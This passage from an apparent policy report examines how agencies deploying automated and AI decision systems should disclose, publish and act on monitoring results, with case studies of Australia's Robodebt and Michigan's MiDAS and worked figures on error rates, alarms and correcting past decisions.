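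Deployers will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about them. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. They can also ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the original evidence rather than default to the system's answer.

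The law requires developers that sell or configure a system for consequential decisions to give deployers some information that usually stays with the developer. They have to explain the system's known limitations and how to monitor it, and report updates that are likely to affect its results. Those reports would help the benefits agency connect a rise in appeals to a new model. The duty may not apply to the developer of a general-purpose model if the developer didn't know the model was part of such a system.

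In Colorado, deployers must keep records for three years, but they don't have to calculate or submit denial, appeal or error rates. From 2028, the attorney general will publish figures on enforcement, such as the number of lawsuits, but not on the decisions themselves. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that the state also dropped the annual impact assessments in the original law. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, but companies usually get 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature's budget for enforcement is based on 0.4 of a full-time employee.

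The exemptions cover many of the decisions discussed so far. Hospitals and health insurers covered by the federal health privacy law are largely exempt, and so are insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC objects to the number of exempt industries and to people being unable to sue under the law themselves. Exempting businesses that already have a specialist regulator can avoid duplication, but it helps the public only if that regulator collects better information.

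### AI in health-insurance denials

Several US states have separate rules for health insurers. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity. Insurers that use AI in these reviews must periodically check its performance and outcomes, and state regulators can inspect the system. Texas's Senate Bill 815, from 2025, bars automated systems from making such denials and lets the insurance commissioner audit how insurers use these systems.

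These laws give regulators access to evidence, but neither requires insurers to publish it. The Cigna case showed that a clinician's signature isn't proof of a real review, so regulators would also need to see the time spent on each file and the override rate.

The federal rules on prior authorisation require insurers to publish how often they deny requests and how often appeals succeed, but the figures don't separate decisions that involved AI.

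| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What deployers must collect or provide | Who receives it | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 | Logs and reports of risks and serious incidents | Provider and authorities | No error rates |
| GDPR and UK data-protection law | In force | Information and human review in individual cases | The person affected | No |
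| Canada's directive | In force for federal departments | Impact assessment and monitoring of outcomes | The department and the public | Partly |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed | Explanations, and records for three years | The person affected; the attorney general when enforcing the law | Enforcement figures only |
| California's SB 1120 | In force | Periodic reviews of performance | State regulators on inspection | No |
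| US federal prior-authorisation rules | In force | Denial rates and success rates of appeals | The public | Yes, but not for AI separately |

None of these rules requires a deployer to publish an error rate from a random audit. The older US audits of food stamps and unemployment benefits do produce published error rates, whether or not the states use AI. If a state let an agent decide food-stamp cases, the agent's mistakes would count towards the state's error rate, but that rate would not separate them from the caseworkers' mistakes.

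### Should deployers publish the results?

Publishing monitoring results lets people outside an organisation check its claims. Without publication, patients can judge Doctronic only by what Utah decides to release, and outsiders needed a lawsuit to learn much about WISeR.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual files, but a weaker one to withhold totals. Totals for small groups still need some care. If a rural office refused only two people under 25 last month, a table of denials by age and stated reason could reveal why a neighbour was refused. The agency can hide such small numbers, but it must also check that nobody can recover them by subtraction, as they could if it published 2,000 denials overall and 1,998 for all other groups combined. Reporting quarterly instead of monthly, or combining small offices, often solves the problem.

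Companies also object that publication would expose trade secrets. A denial rate reveals very little about how a model works, whereas a prompt or a fraud threshold may reveal a lot. The court in the nH Predict lawsuit made a similar distinction when it let UnitedHealth keep the source code private. In a 2025 case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers an explanation secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. Colorado's law is weaker because it lets a company withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the person it has done so.

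Gaming is a more serious problem. Applicants could exploit a published ceiling or fraud rule, and deployers could improve a published figure by discouraging appeals or choosing lenient auditors.

Most of these problems concern particular details and measures, so they don't justify keeping everything secret. Every quarter, the benefits agency could publish its numbers of approvals, denials, escalations, appeals and reversals, along with error rates from a random audit and their margins of error. It would keep its fraud thresholds confidential and let an outside auditor recheck part of the audit sample. Readers could then check whether a fall in appeals reflected fewer errors.

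## What should happen when monitoring finds a problem?

An error rate helps applicants only if someone acts on it. The benefits agency should decide before launch what will trigger a response, what the response will be and who can order it. Otherwise, the agent will keep refusing 100 people a day while managers argue about these questions.

### Graded responses

| Response | When it fits | Effect on new claims |
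|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A figure has moved, but nobody knows why | None yet |
| Tighten a limit | Errors are concentrated in large or low-confidence claims | More claims go to caseworkers |
| Return a type of case to people | The fault affects claims that staff can pick out | Caseworkers decide all claims of that type |
| Suspend the agent | The fault is serious and nobody can tell which claims are safe | Caseworkers decide everything |
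| Reopen past decisions | Staff have confirmed a fault | None, but earlier applicants get a new decision |

Suppose an alarm goes off and a caseworker reads 30 recent denials. Normally four or five would be wrong. If 12 are wrong, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce that many errors less than one time in 1,000. If all 12 involve pension statements, caseworkers can take over every claim that includes one. The agency should identify those claims from the application form, since an agent that misreads pension statements may also fail to recognise them. If the 12 have nothing obvious in common, the agency should at least stop the agent from denying claims by itself.

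The response should suit the fault. Lowering the amount the agent can approve limits the damage from wrongful approvals but does little for people whose small claims the agent wrongly refuses. The agency could also return to the previous version of the model or prompt, but it should test that version first. Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing new software from the servers that were working properly.

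Recent responses to problems have mostly been mild. Medicare sent warning letters to WISeR contractors, and in May 2026 Utah proposed taking a heart drug off Doctronic's list, but both services kept running. Amsterdam went further in 2023, when it ended its Smart Check pilot after poor results on live applications.

The person who can suspend the agent shouldn't depend on the savings it produces. The agency also needs a test to decide when to switch the agent back on. The agency could have the suspended agent decide new pension claims without acting on its decisions. If the agent misreads none of 100 such claims, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on its rate of misreading.

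### Where to set the alarm

A sensitive alarm catches problems sooner but also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. The agency's cumulative-sum chart raises the alarm when its running total passes 45. Lower alarm levels would have roughly these effects:

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching a rise from 100 to 110 denials a day | Time between false alarms with 40 charts |
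|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 8 months | 6 working days | 4 working days |
| 36 | 2 years | 8 working days | 13 working days |
| 45 | Nearly 7 years | 9–10 working days | 2 months |

Lowering the level from 45 to 27 would prevent about 36 extra denials each time the rate rose this much. But with 40 charts, it would also cause a false alarm almost every week. That is acceptable if the agency responds by reading 30 files, which takes about a day, but it is far too often to suspend the agent. The agency can therefore investigate at the lower level and require confirmation from the files before doing anything more disruptive.

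Some events are serious enough that the deployer should act on a single case rather than wait for statistics. If a patient bleeds after an AI wrongly renews a blood thinner, the deployer should stop those renewals the same day and then find out whether the case was isolated.

### What delay costs

The agent's 300 wrongful denials a month come to 15 per working day. If the agency relies on appeals, three months could easily pass before it acts:

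| Stage | Working days | People wrongly denied in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants appeal and get decisions | 40 | 600 |
| Staff notice a pattern in the reversals | 10 | 150 |
| Managers agree on a response | 10 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 900 |

Caseworkers would have made some of these mistakes too. If they wrongly denied 10% of the same people, as assumed earlier, 810 people would have received a correct decision without the delay. At the rates in the earlier example, appeals would eventually correct 360 of the 900 mistakes, leaving 540 people without money they are entitled to.

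A random audit can shorten the first stage because it doesn't depend on anyone appealing. The last stage is the easiest to shorten. If managers have already agreed how to respond to a given result, they can act the next day, which would spare about 135 people a wrongful denial.

### Taking the work back

An agency can suspend its agent only if people can do the agent's work. Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a new claim. The 450 claims the agent settles each day would take 225 hours, which is a seven-hour day for about 32 people. If the agency can spare only ten, they will decide 140 claims a day and the backlog will grow by 310. After a month, 6,200 people will be waiting, most of whom the agent would have paid correctly.

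With ten people, it makes more sense to take back only the denials. That requires about seven caseworkers, who would prevent most of the wrongful denials but let through more wrongful approvals.

Caseworkers already decide a random 2% of claims, but that is only nine a day, too few to keep a team of 32 in practice. The agency could train staff from other departments and have them take over all claims for a day every few months. These rehearsals would also show in advance whether the agency can find 32 people.

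When the online part of its Robodebt scheme failed, Australia's welfare department had to bring in large numbers of staff quickly, using short contracts and labour-hire firms, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). The summary condenses the findings of a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry. Some staff told the commission they felt ill-prepared to help vulnerable people.

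### Robodebt

Robodebt used a fixed formula, not an AI agent, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the system infers that she hid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. She then owes money unless she can prove otherwise, and the work in question may have been five years earlier.

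Officials had warnings from the beginning:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | In the department's own analysis, over 95% of debts based on averages differed from manual calculations | Work on the scheme continued |
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law | Officials removed the references to averaging from the proposal |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot didn't respond, so their debts would probably rest on averages | Officials dropped a written briefing for the department's head |
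| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averages couldn't prove a debt | The department didn't appeal and kept using averages |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that the method broke the law | The government stopped relying on averages alone in November |

The March 2017 ruling, by the law professor Terry Carney, was one of many. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114 (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). The department treated this disagreement as permission to continue. But when four in five rulings go against a method, the sensible course is to seek a definitive ruling from a higher body.

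An appeal would also have made the dispute public, because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this first level. Kyrou recounts that an internal recommendation in May 2018 opposed a challenge partly because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department could therefore obey each ruling for the person concerned and keep using the method for everyone else. The Attorney-General's Department quotes the commission's conclusion that "the availability of individual recourse to review could make no impression" on such a failure.

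The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the official in charge of appeals told the commission she hadn't read Carney's ruling, and that her branch couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Her point about the 13,000 is fair, but the 431 decisions that questioned averaging came to only about five a month. If staff had labelled each ruling with its main reason when it arrived, one person could have read all 431. Even that might not have been enough, because the department compiled summaries of the relevant cases and its chief lawyer received them.

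The department did pause the system in January 2017, but the aim was to fix problems with how people experienced it, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The department resumed using the system after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in April that it complied with the law. Officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal advice. The Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one for their part in misleading the Ombudsman and the other for misleading colleagues who were preparing the original proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

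The pause would have been a good time to check a random sample of debts against payslips. Instead, nearly three years passed before the government stopped relying on averages, and the scheme closed in June 2020. The government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. It had expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion, but the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men affected by the scheme who had died by suicide.

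The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and wanted important tribunal rulings to reach senior officials. Under the law that Kyrou describes, the head of a new tribunal must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and the tribunal must publish decisions with major legal or policy implications. Kyrou expects these and related powers to prevent another Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney is more cautious, calling the reforms' potential to address systemic harm promising but untested. Publishing a ruling makes it harder to ignore, but someone in the department still has to change the system.

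### Michigan's false fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of claimants of fraud. Those accused could lose their benefits, part of their wages and their tax refunds. When claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers found that the state had no supporting evidence, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

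Another warning was the growth of the agency's fund for penalties and interest, which rose from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service. This 33-fold increase was a strong reason to check a few hundred files, though it doesn't prove that the penalties were wrong, since the state had previously neglected to collect them.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and required trained staff to review every case, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). This protected new claimants but not people it had already accused. In a first review of 22,427 older cases, the state found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

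A fuller review ended in August 2017. It covered people who had received a penalty and never appealed:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer had started the case | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

An agency that treated silence as acceptance would have counted all 62,784 findings as correct. The 44% is also a poor result for human review, though investigators may have received different kinds of cases from the ones the computer decided alone.

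Some people didn't appeal because they didn't know they had to. David Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that his notice went to the wrong address and that the agency then found him at fault by default. The state eventually claimed he owed more than $25,000.

The state agreed to refund $20.8 million after the review, and it had already dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press (2017). A separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after the case began, Bridge Michigan reported.

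### When a measure becomes a target

Monitoring can fail even when managers watch the figures closely, because staff may find ways to improve a figure without improving the decisions. This problem is often called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Robodebt's managers measured success by savings and completed reviews, and neither figure depended on whether the debts were real.

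**Appeals.** If the benefits agency rewards managers for reducing appeals, helpline staff could start logging objections as "enquiries" and asking callers to send their documents again. If they did this with 80 of the usual 200 appeals a month, recorded appeals would fall by 40% with no change in the agent. To detect this, the agency can compare appeals with enquiries about denials, which would rise by 80. It can also audit denials that nobody appealed. Better decisions would lower the share of these that are wrong, but obstruction would raise it, here from about 9% to nearly 12%. The agency would need a large sample to confirm a difference that small.

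The team that runs the agent can raise the agent's measured accuracy without improving the agent, by having it escalate more of the uncertain claims. In the earlier threshold example, this raised the figure from 94.3% to 96.1%. The agency should therefore report accuracy alongside the share of claims escalated. It can also test the agent on a fixed set of past claims, including hard ones, with no option to escalate.

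If managers want a steady 20% denial rate, the team could rank each day's 500 claims and deny the weakest 100. This quota would wrongly deny at least 40 people on a day when only 60 applicants aren't entitled, and wrongly approve at least 40 on a day when 140 aren't. The control chart would look perfect, which is suspicious because chance alone should move the count by about nine denials either way on a typical day. A count between 98 and 102 would normally occur on about one day in five, so 20 such days in a row would be strong evidence of a quota. An audit of both approvals and denials would then show the harm.

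These pairs of figures work because the easiest way to improve one makes the other worse or leaves it unchanged. They don't protect against a team that chooses its own auditors or handles audited cases with extra care. Someone outside the team should therefore draw the audit sample, and only after the decisions are final.

### Correcting past decisions

Once the agency has found a fault, it has to work out when the fault began. The agent may have been making the mistake for weeks before the first complaint. The agency can look up when it changed the model, prompt or data source, and run old claims through each earlier version until the mistake disappears.

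Next, it has to find the people affected. In three months the agent denies 6,000 claims, and appeals reverse 360 of those decisions. The other 5,640 include 540 wrongful denials. At 15 minutes a file, ten caseworkers could check them all in about four weeks. But if they get 90% of the files right, they will correct 486 wrongful denials and also overturn 510 correct ones.

A narrower search overturns fewer correct denials. Suppose the agency's records show that 800 of these denials involved a pension statement, and that half of those were wrong. Caseworkers would correct 360 wrongful denials and mistakenly overturn 40 correct ones, in about 200 hours. The agency should then check a random sample of the remaining 4,840 files, because they contain 140 wrongful denials and the check may reveal a different fault.

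If most decisions are wrong, or the method is unlawful, it is fairer to cancel them all than to make people wait for individual reviews. The Australian government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on income averaging. In 2020 it planned to refund 373,000 people an average of A$1,900 each, and it set aside almost 50,000 more debts on which nobody had paid anything (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, *Rewinding Robodebt*, 2020).

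People who never appealed may also not respond to a letter inviting them to apply for a correction. Michigan's review covered them without requiring an appeal, but the later class action had a deadline for claim forms, announced in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Wrongful unemployment class action settlement deadlines approach in early April* (2023). The agency already knows how much benefit it withheld, so it should pay that amount without being asked. Forms are sometimes necessary to establish other losses, such as a home lost because of a false accusation. If an address is out of date, the agency can try phone numbers, e-mail and other government records.

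Repaying the money may not undo the damage. Carr describes people who went bankrupt or lost their homes after MiDAS accused them, and some who still fail credit checks. A deployer therefore has to send the correction to everyone who received the original decision, including debt collectors, credit agencies and courts.

The search will also turn up wrongful approvals. A benefits agency can stop future payments, but it would be harsh to demand past payments back from people who gave accurate information and have since spent the money. In prescribing, wrongful approvals are the urgent errors because patients may still be taking the drug. A doctor should phone those patients before anyone starts the statistical analysis.
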